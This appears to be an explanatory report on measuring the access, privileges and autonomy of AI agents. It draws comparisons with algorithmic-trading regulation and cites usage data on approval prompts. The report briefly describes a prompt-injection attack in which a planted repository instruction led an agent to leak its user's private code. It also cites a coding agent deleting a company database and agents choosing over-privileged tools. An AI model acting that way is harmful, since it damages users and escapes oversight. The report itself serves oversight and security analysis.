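# Measuring the access, privileges and autonomy of deployed AI agents

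## What it means for an AI agent to hold authority

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running a program, sending a message, changing a record or paying a bill. People and companies now use agents for work in software, customer service, finance and transport, often without approving each step. Measuring agents' access, privileges and autonomy means finding out how much they can change, how much they do change, and how closely anyone supervises them. No single statistic measures all three. Financial regulators, software companies, network operators and academic researchers each count what appears in their own records, and they count different kinds of things.

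The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, adopts a practical definition in which an agent is any AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. This definition is broad, but tool use leaves traces that an analyst can count.

### Tools, loops and credentials

Developers build most of today's agents around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. Surrounding software, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. A tool is anything the harness can operate on the model's behalf, such as an email account or a payment service, and each request to use one is a tool call. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes the result as a loop in which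 the model plans a step, the harness carries it out with a tool, and the outcome goes back to the model as input. This repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. The loop lets an agent run a program, read the error message and try something else, which a chatbot that answers once cannot do. Self-driving cars and chess engines also run in loops, as Reid and colleagues note, and so do the trading programs that regulators have monitored for years.

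An agent can use a tool only if the system at the other end accepts its request, so agents act through accounts and credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that prove who is asking. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways to give an agent this access. A user may lend the agent their own account, so that it acts as that person, or an organisation may issue the agent its own identity. The choice affects any attempt to count agents, because the activity records of an agent on a borrowed account can look like an employee's.

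Authority is what an agent is able and permitted to change in the world without someone else having to act. For example, a coding agent at an ordinary company might be able to run any shell command, which lets it move and delete files, install software and contact other machines. It might also hold a cloud administrator's key, which gives it full control of the servers and databases the company rents. Yet so far it may have edited only test files, the programs that check whether the product works. Whether this agent has a great deal of authority or hardly any depends on which of several quantities one measures, and people arguing about AI agents often switch from one to another.

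### Access and privilege

Access is the set of systems, data and accounts that an agent can reach. Privilege is what it may do with them: read, write, delete, pay, or grant rights to others. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) drew this distinction, defining access as the ability to use information stored in a computer and a permission as a particular form of access, such as reading or writing. An agent can have either without the other. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a system that can open and read a social media site but has no permission to post. A system may also have permission to post but no means of reaching the site.

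Software platforms group privileges into levels. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, ranks its roles from lowest to highest as Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. Amazon's cloud service classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. Parkinson and colleagues suggest giving such levels numerical weights, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. They note that an administrator chooses the weights, which don't measure the probability of an attack or the likely loss.

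The coding agent scores near the maximum on both access and privilege. Its access covers every file its account can open on the developer's machine and everything the company keeps in the cloud. Its privilege is at the highest level because an administrator can create new accounts and grant them rights that outlast the original key. Yet an inventory of its tools might list only the shell, so the number of tools is a poor guide to an agent's reach when one of them can start any program on the machine.

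### Autonomy and consequence

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human direction or approval in a given deployment. Some researchers grade it on five-level scales. It is a property of the deployment rather than the model, so the same model can draft commands for a person to run at one company and run them without being asked at another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for adjusting an agent's authority while it works, lists autonomy separately from the resources an agent may access, the value of the transactions it may make and its right to delegate. Under this proposal, an agent can lose the right to execute trades but still be allowed to analyse and recommend them.

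Having the shell and the key does not determine how autonomous the coding agent is. If the developer has to confirm every command, the agent cannot delete a database without approval. It can if the developer has switched on auto-approve, a setting that lets actions go ahead without a human agreeing to each one. Switching it on takes a moment and does not change the agent's credentials. One way to measure this autonomy is the unsupervised action rate, the share of an agent's actions that no human approved or reviewed before they took effect. With auto-approve on and nobody reviewing, the coding agent's rate is 100%, even though all its actions are routine, such as edits to test files.

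A low rate can also mislead. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define an approval as a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of wider powers, but people can confirm without checking what they are confirming. Reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Records of approvals rarely show whether the reviewers had any of these.

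Consequence is a property of a single action. It has two parts, the size of the effect and whether anyone can reverse it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat the two separately in *Intelligent AI Delegation*: an agent can redo a draft email or remove a flag from a database entry, but an email to a customer, a financial trade or the deletion of a database has outside effects that nobody can simply undo. A list of permissions leaves out much of this. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that permission to send email doesn't specify which email. They would rather define authority by its effects: the data an agent reads or discloses, the records it changes and the money it spends.

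Deployed agents sometimes act with more autonomy on low-risk tasks than on riskier ones. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents from 1 to 10, once for risk and once for autonomy, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether a computer system was healthy averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are a model's judgements, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The decimals are therefore unreliable, but the gap between the two groups is large enough that it would remain even if the scores were considerably off.

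Everything the coding agent has done so far scores close to zero for consequence, because programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can restore a spoiled test file in seconds. But one command it has not run would delete the database the company's customers depend on. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent did this to a real company in nine seconds, which leaves a supervisor almost no time to interrupt.

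Authority also depends on scale, meaning the number of agents and of actions they take, and adding up each agent's permissions does not capture its effect. Wei and Xiong observe that two agents allowed to make one purchase each will buy two things, even if the task called for one. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, adds that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access, and that agents that can write to each other's files or exchange messages can do things together that no single agent's permissions reveal. Parisel proposes treating each agent as if it had the powers of every agent it could strongly influence. This errs on the side of caution because it counts possible influence, whether or not any occurs.

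### Granted or exercised, stock or flow

The coding agent looks alarming if judged by the permissions its owner has granted, but harmless if judged by those it has used. Such gaps are normal. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but they suggest that most of the permissions in a tally will be unused.

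The access an agent has been granted matters, as well as how the agent has used it. In an attack that Parkinson and colleagues describe, someone planted an instruction in a public code repository. An agent read it, went into its user's private repositories and published what it found there. The user had not asked for this, and a log of the agent's earlier work might not have shown that it could happen, but the attacker was able to exploit access the agent already had. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to cover both what agents do and the unauthorised effects that remain possible.

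An agent may also be able to do more than anyone meant to allow. Suppose the company had never given the coding agent the administrator's key, but a developer had left a copy in a file on the same machine. The agent could open that file through its shell and use the key without permission, and an official register of grants would omit this access. Parkinson and colleagues use the term effective authority to cover such cases. It means everything an agent can cause its deployment to do, directly or through any credential within its reach. This concept is better for judging risk, but effective authority is harder to count because somebody has to look for stray keys.

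The number of outstanding credentials is a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment, while the number of actions per day is a flow. If the company runs fifty copies of its coding agent, each with its own administrator's key and each making 400 tool calls a day, the stock is fifty keys and the flow is 20,000 tool calls a day, none of which touches the cloud. The flow may fall to zero at the weekend, but the stock stays at fifty until someone revokes a key.

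Flows also give most weight to whatever agents do most often. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, and its researchers acknowledge that this over-represents work that takes many calls in a row, such as repeated edits to files. In such a sample, an agent that makes 400 small edits counts 400 times as much as an agent that makes one large payment.

### Least privilege

In computer security, the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in their 1975 paper, is that a program or user should have only the privileges necessary for the job. If an account lacks permission to delete a database, nobody can use it to do so, whether by mistake or after stealing the account. The coding agent needs to read the company's code, write to one folder and run the tests. Under this principle, it should have its cloud key removed and work in a shell that cannot reach beyond the project.

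The principle of least privilege assumes that somebody knows in advance what the job requires. With ordinary software somebody usually does, because programmers have written down the steps. An agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to write a report from company records and can either process them locally or send them to an outside service. Both plans produce the report, but in the second the outside service sees the records. Wei and Xiong conclude that permissions matching the second plan exactly would satisfy least privilege and still be excessive, because the local plan requires no disclosure.

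Convenience also leads people to give agents more access than a task needs. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a common type of access token. The assistant gains about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the user might next ask it to repair some code, which requires writing, and then to work in a different repository. Most people would rather issue the broad token once. Agents also choose more privilege than they need. In a test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. An auditor can count the privileges an agent holds, but excess privilege is hard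 to measure because what the agent needs depends on a plan that does not exist yet.

### Why count, and what to ask of a count

Governments are one source of demand for such numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, lists access and permissions among the features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control of an AI system, and leaves policymakers to decide whether to regulate them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that starting with access and permissions is practical because an organisation can check today what its systems can reach and do, whereas experts disagree on which abilities would make a system dangerous and at what level. Counts are also needed to test the disputed claim that AI with little place in the economy can do little harm, since testing it requires knowing how large a place AI has.

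The same five questions apply to every attempt to count agents' authority, and applying them to the vendor's figure of 1% shows how much they can reveal.

1. What does the measure count? Here it is the permissions an account used, as a share of those it held. The accounts need not belong to AI agents.
2. Who can see it? The vendor and its customers can, through records of their own cloud systems. An outsider cannot repeat the calculation.
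3. Does it show grants or use? It shows both, which is rare, but only as a ratio, and 1% of a million permissions is far more than half of ten.
4. Who has an interest in the number? A company with software for trimming permissions to sell gains from a low figure. Anthropic, for its part, sells the agents whose supervision it measures.
5. What does it miss? Permission to list file names weighs as much in the ratio as permission to delete a database, and nothing in it reveals whether a person had to agree before the account acted.

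## Algorithmic trading: how regulators count automated decisions

Financial regulators were counting decisions delegated to software long before companies ran agents built on language models. In algorithmic trading, a program decides some or all of the details of an order, such as whether to buy, when, at what price and how much, and sends the order to an exchange. These programs can only trade, but they trade with real money and too fast for a person to approve each order. They also leave unusually good records. Regulators and researchers measure algorithmic trading by asking firms to declare whether they meet a legal definition, by marking each order, or by studying trading patterns in accounts.

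### Declaring firms

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading in Article 4(1)(39) as trading where a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders with "limited or no human intervention". The definition excludes software that only passes orders to an exchange or processes trades already made. The UK has kept this definition, which appears in the FCA's *algorithmic trading* glossary entry.

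Regulators read the second condition strictly, so a firm can't escape the definition just by keeping a person involved. A supplementary rule, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats human intervention as limited whenever an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, takes the same position in a briefing to national supervisors. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading is algorithmic if an algorithm sets any parameter of the order, even when humans intervene. The TRADE reported that an earlier clarification included programs that only split a large order into pieces or redirect the unfilled part to another exchange.

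Algorithmic traders under this definition include both a fund manager who chooses every share herself and uses a program only to split her orders into smaller ones, and a firm whose programs choose what to buy and when.

Firms that meet the definition must notify their regulator, and *Algorithmic trading*, a web page from the Dutch regulator AFM, gives the email address for doing so. The low threshold makes sense for supervision because it brings firms under the rules before anything has gone wrong. It is much less useful for measurement, because a list of notifications shows which firms have delegated something but not how much. Once most firms are on the list, it will hardly change however much more they delegate.

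### Marking orders

Flags on individual orders give a finer measure. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) requires trading venues to record, for every order, which person or algorithm was responsible for the investment decision and which was responsible for execution. The fund manager's orders would show a person in the first field and an algorithm in the second. If a program picked the shares and a trader placed the orders by hand, the two entries would be reversed.

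These two fields are about as close as any official record comes to the unsupervised action rate, but they show who or what made a decision, not whether anyone reviewed it before it took effect.

US futures exchanges use a simpler tag that marks an electronic order as manual or automated. (A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as oil or a basket of shares, at a later date.) In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, Haynes and Roberts (2019) analysed transactions at CME, the largest futures exchange group, for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. They calculated the share of each contract's volume that came from automated orders between November 2016 and October 2018, and how often automated orders traded with each other.

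| Futures contract | Automated share of volume | Both sides automated | One side automated | Neither side automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese yen | 88.6% | 80.0% | 17.1% | 2.3% |
| Euro | 82.0% | 69.4% | 25.1% | 4.6% |
| E-mini S&P 500 (US share index) | 72.9% | 55.3% | 35.1% | 8.9% |
| Crude oil | 69.4% | 49.9% | 39.0% | 9.0% |
| Live cattle | 60.4% | 37.0% | 46.7% | 16.0% |
| Corn | 52.5% | 29.0% | 46.9% | 20.4% |

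The last three columns add up to slightly less than 100% because some trades take place off the electronic platform. Across all of CME's product groups, automated trading makes up about 70% of volume, up from about 65% in the previous two years.

Even with records this good, the automated share depends on how one counts. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, and the first column counts each side separately, which gives 52.5% for corn. Of that same corn trading, 29% had no manual order on either side, and 76% involved a program on at least one side.

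The automated share of trading can also move in the opposite direction from automated volume. In Nasdaq 100 futures, the automated share fell from 77.1% to 74.0%, the only decline among the products that Haynes and Roberts examined individually. But total volume grew from 134 million to 176 million contracts, so automated volume rose by roughly a quarter. In E-mini S&P 500 futures, the share rose while automated volume fell, because fewer contracts were traded overall.

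Counting accounts would give yet another result. Haynes and Roberts class an account as large on any day when it contributes at least 0.5% of a product's volume. In the E-mini, only 424 accounts ever reached that size, while more than 115,000 appeared as small traders, yet automated orders from the large accounts made up 52.7% of all volume. The automated share also depends on the type of trade. It was 77% for ordinary E-mini volume but only 32% for spreads, which are trades in several contracts at once.

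Another CFTC report from the same month covered 30 futures contracts from 2013 to 2018. National Law Review's *CFTC Staff Issues Research Report on Impact of Automated Orders* (2019) reports that the percentage of automated orders had risen in every market. According to Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated*, livestock was the only one of eight markets below 70%. That seems inconsistent with the 52.5% figure for corn, unless the two were measured in different units. Haynes and Roberts weight each trade by the number of contracts, whereas a count of orders or trades gives a small automated order as much weight as a large manual one. Both series end in 2018, so they are a benchmark for automation at that time rather than now.

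### Classifying accounts by behaviour

Where orders carry no suitable mark, researchers can infer what kind of trader is behind an account from what it does. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, did this for more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini in early May 2010. They were looking for intermediaries, traders who buy and sell all day and avoid building up a large position. To qualify, an account had to pass three tests, based on its trading over three days:

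- It traded at least 10 contracts on one of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume.
- Its position during the day typically strayed from the closing one by no more than 0.5% of its daily volume, measured minute by minute.

An account that traded 20,000 contracts a day could therefore end the day holding at most about 1,000, and its position could vary by only about 100 during the day. Of the accounts that met these limits, Kirilenko and colleagues labelled the 16 most active High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. On an average day, 15 High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of total volume.

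Researchers can also rely on an exchange's own classification of traders. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan used data in which Nasdaq, the US stock exchange company, had identified the high-frequency traders. As Kirilenko and colleagues point out, Nasdaq used both qualitative and quantitative criteria, and the data covered only its own exchanges, which handled about a third of trading in Nasdaq-listed stocks in late 2010. A firm that traded little on Nasdaq could have traded heavily elsewhere.

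An account's trading behaviour shows its role in the market, but not whether a program runs it. A pension fund might sell through a fully automated system all day without resembling a high-frequency trader, because its net sales keep growing. The most consequential algorithm in the flash crash of May 2010 traded this way.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The main official account is a joint staff report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets. The report is on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) page, and Kirilenko and colleagues quote it at length.

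At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it already owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". It sold more when trading volume rose, even if volume rose because prices were falling. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1% of that morning's level.

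An automatic safeguard at CME then halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover, but the damage had already spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

Regulators and academics had nearly complete records of the crash, including the buyer and seller in each E-mini trade, and still disagreed about the cause. According to the joint report, the large sell order started the chain of events. The report also notes that high-frequency traders first bought from the seller, then sold off about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, while prices fell further. Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in those traders' positions with changes in price, second by second, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the three days before.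 In their view, the intermediaries lacked the capacity to absorb so much selling. Together, the intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

The fund's conduct was also in dispute. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that would execute immediately against waiting bids, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to a nervous market and a shortage of buyers before the big order arrived.

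These explanations overlap more than they conflict, and the joint report drew partly on an early version of the Kirilenko analysis. A very large order with no price limit reached buyers who could take on little more inventory. The finding that fast traders behaved as usual is evidence against a malfunction in their programs, but it doesn't rule out that they contributed to the fall, because their usual behavior included selling into a falling market.

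Regulators would have had no warning of the crash from the shares of trading they track. High Frequency Traders' share of volume fell from 34% to 29% that day, although they traded far more than usual because total volume more than doubled. The instructions one program had received and the amount of selling the market could absorb were more informative, and a count of automated orders includes neither.

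### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of software it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, describes the sequence of events.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August,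 the eighth server therefore ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

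Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had set these messages up as alerts and staff did not generally read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, and Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. People were watching, but this supervision could not stop the router.

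Power Peg also shows that a record of use misses access that goes unused. Such a record would have shown no activity from 2003 to 2012, although the function stayed connected to the market throughout. The coding agent with the unused administrator's key scored close to zero for consequence for the same reason. A flag marking orders as automated would not have helped either, because the router's orders were also automated the day before the accident.

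### Limits on what programs may do

The SEC had already adopted a rule to prevent this sort of accident, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers with access to a market to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and block orders above preset credit and capital limits, and the chief executive has to certify those controls. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but it had no adequate check on what the router sent out, such as a comparison with the orders that had gone in. A company leaves the same gap if it inspects an AI agent's instructions but not its actions.

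European rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, covers trading algorithms from testing onwards. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes and the venues it uses. In the terms used for AI agents, these are numerical limits on access and privilege.

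Further controls apply while the algorithm runs. Firms have to block orders that are unusually large or outside a set price range, and cap the number of messages they send. After a set number of repeated executions, the system has to disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. A low enough limit on Knight's router could have ended the episode early. RTS 6 also requires alerts within five seconds of a problem, a period in which Knight's router averaged about 7,400 executions.

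Every firm also needs an off switch, which the rule calls "kill functionality". It cancels unexecuted orders but cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to dispose of whatever the router had bought before someone pressed it. To make the switch usable, firms have to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Once a year, they must also assess their algorithms and controls, test whether their systems can handle twice their recent peak in messages and trades, and have senior management approve the result.

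ESMA issued its 2026 briefing because, despite these requirements, supervisors in different countries had diverged on pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, the section on pre-trade controls draws on a 2024 review, which followed another flash crash, in Nordic stock markets in 2022. In the briefing, ESMA also tells supervisors to check how firms deal with AI in their yearly self-assessments. In the United States, the CFTC, which has some of the best figures on automation, proposed detailed pre-trade risk controls for automated futures trading in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

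### A large share of trading and a small share of GDP

The US securities and commodities industry produces between 1% and 2% of the country's GDP, while 70% of CME's futures volume was automated by 2018. The two percentages measure different things, because GDP includes the value the industry adds through its services but not the value of the assets that change hands. On an ordinary day in early May 2010, traders exchanged about 2.4 million E-mini contracts worth around $50,000 each. That is $120 billion in a single product, or roughly three times what the entire US economy produced in a day.

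The comparison shows that GDP can reveal little about a transfer of authority. If a broker charges the same commission for an automated order as for the manual order it replaces, the industry's measured output stays the same. Programs can therefore take over most of a market's decisions without changing its share of GDP. GDP also leaves out trading losses such as Knight's, along with the gains other traders made from much of that loss.

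An industry's small share of GDP is also a poor guide to how much depends on it. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research that found the E-mini contributed more than any other US share-index product to setting the overall price of the stock market. Still, trading is a favourable case for the argument that automated systems can gain authority before economic statistics reflect it, because trading's output consists largely of moving other people's assets around. Automation in a factory or a law firm might show up in output sooner.

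### Why agents are harder to count

An exchange sees every order because nobody can trade there without sending one. All E-mini trading takes place on one platform, so Kirilenko and colleagues could examine every account. Share trading is already harder to track, because trades in the same stock are split between venues and no exchange's own data covers them all.

AI agents' actions are even more scattered. The coding agent described earlier might edit files on a laptop, send an email, change a cloud database and, if someone has authorized it to make payments, buy more storage. The laptop, email provider, cloud company and payment network would each record only one of these actions. No single place has a record of every agent's actions, and nothing guarantees that the separate records can be linked afterwards, especially if the agent used an employee's account.

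Agents' actions are also hard to add together. A regulator can meaningfully total a million orders because each has a product, a price and a quantity, but a deleted file, a customer email and a software update have no common unit. An exchange can also refuse an order that lacks a flag showing whether a person or a program produced it, whereas email servers and file systems usually accept an agent's work without one.

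Even the limits on trading algorithms apply only partly to AI agents. A trading firm can list in advance the products an algorithm may trade and the largest position it may take, because the algorithm has one kind of job. As with least privilege, this is harder for a general-purpose agent. A cap on spending or on repeated actions would work for both, and a company can impose one on its own agents without waiting for a regulator, but outsiders would have no way of knowing how many companies had done so.

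## Shell access and approval: the records of one coding agent

The maker of an agent often knows how much freedom companies give it, which outsiders rarely do. Anthropic published some of what it knows about its coding agent, Claude Code, in two releases from February and August 2026. Like the coding agent in the earlier example, Claude Code works through a shell, the computer's command line. Under its original settings, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic can therefore measure how often users interrupt the agent, how they respond to its prompts, and what they have granted it, such as standing permission to run certain commands.

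### How long the agent works before it stops

In the February study that scored tool calls for risk and autonomy, Anthropic also timed Claude Code's turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work on a message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed from month to month, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

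Turn duration is an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Turns can get shorter even as people delegate more, because a faster model, or an agent that splits a job among several copies of itself, finishes the same work sooner. Many cautious new users joining can also shorten the typical turn, even if existing users don't change their habits.

Waiting can lengthen an agent's run without adding to its work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by a software analytics company of its customers' Claude Code records, describes an agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another agent woke every ten minutes, checked something and produced nothing.

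Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, provide a second outside check, using session logs that open-source developers had agreed to make public.

| Source | Whose Claude Code use | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users, late 2025 to early 2026 | 45 seconds | 25 minutes, rising to 45 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers who publish their logs, 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
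| Jellyfish Research | Companies that use its analytics software, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and includes idle time, which probably explains some of its higher figures. Otherwise the three sources agree that most turns end within about a minute and very few last close to an hour.

An agent can do harm even in a short turn. In the case Mallett reported, a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, about a fifth of the median turn.

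### Approving less and interrupting more

More experienced users give Claude Code more freedom. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Some of this difference may come from people changing a default they never liked. It may also partly reflect who remains, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to stay for 750 sessions.

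Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's interpretation is that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a user who never looks at the screen has little reason to interrupt. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were mainly trying to get better work out of the agent, and the interrupt rate does not measure how many harmful actions they stopped.

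Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Users objected after about 46% of prompts, but by then the agent had finished and any command had already run. The results also conflict with Anthropic's on how often the agent asks questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and recommends such questions as a form of oversight. In the public logs, the agent asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Developers who publish their sessions are an unusual group, so Anthropic's figure may still be right for its users as a whole.

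These figures leave out agents that run from a script with nobody at the keyboard, which may be the least supervised of all. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, says this kind of use makes up a substantial share of activity.

### Tool calls by other companies' agents

The February release also covers agents that other companies build on Claude through Anthropic's API, the interface by which outside software sends requests to the model. Here Anthropic sees individual tool calls along with the instructions and conversation that preceded them, but it cannot reliably link the calls into sessions. It had Claude classify the same 998,481 calls that it scored for risk and autonomy:

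- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes counted people who weren't steering the agent. For example, an agent that moderates a forum reads messages from people who aren't supervising it. At least 27% of calls therefore came from agents with no sign of a person in the visible record, though some of those agents may still have had a reviewer at a later stage, in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic cannot see.

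Even if the 73% figure is correct, it doesn't give the rate of unsupervised actions, because a person can be involved without approving or reviewing the action. Involvement also falls with task complexity, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

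A risk score of 1 means that an action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to follow explicit instructions, and a high score means that it operates independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the levels in between, so an autonomy score of 8 does not mean twice as much independence as a 4, and the scores are better for comparing groups of actions than for judging a single action.

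Claude also scored actions that may never have happened. Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, but Anthropic could not tell whether any money moved. Hidden code for stealing access keys had the highest risk score of any group in Anthropic's published examples, at 6.0, but Anthropic believes that many actions of this type were security tests.

### Standing permissions and habitual approval

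Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the August release, has better figures on what users have granted. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% of these rules allow any command, and another 43% allow any use of an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. That code can delete files or start other programs, so allowing any use of Python is nearly as broad as allowing any command.

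Anthropic does not specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly half of active users had given the agent effectively unlimited use of the shell; in the second, about a quarter had. Either way, what the command can reach depends on the machine and account it runs under, so a rule that is harmless in an isolated test environment is dangerous on a machine that holds a copy of the administrator's key.

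A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python". The paper gives no percentage, so we can't tell whether the practice is more common at OpenAI than among Anthropic's customers.

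Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Anthropic, however, takes it as a sign that many people click through without reading, and contrasts it with the plans Claude sometimes submits before starting work, of which users reject 39%. In a snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues present as illustrative, 720 of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex needed permission to go beyond its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. An automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired or bored, allowed 713 of them, or 99%.

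The rejected plans are not a fair comparison either. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, not because she thinks it is dangerous. Salerno, Gao and colleagues recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. The contrast still fits with how people divide the work. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users may be paying attention at the planning stage, where they have opinions.

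Salerno and colleagues also asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their care in such surveys, so actual attention is probably lower.

### Automated checking becomes the default

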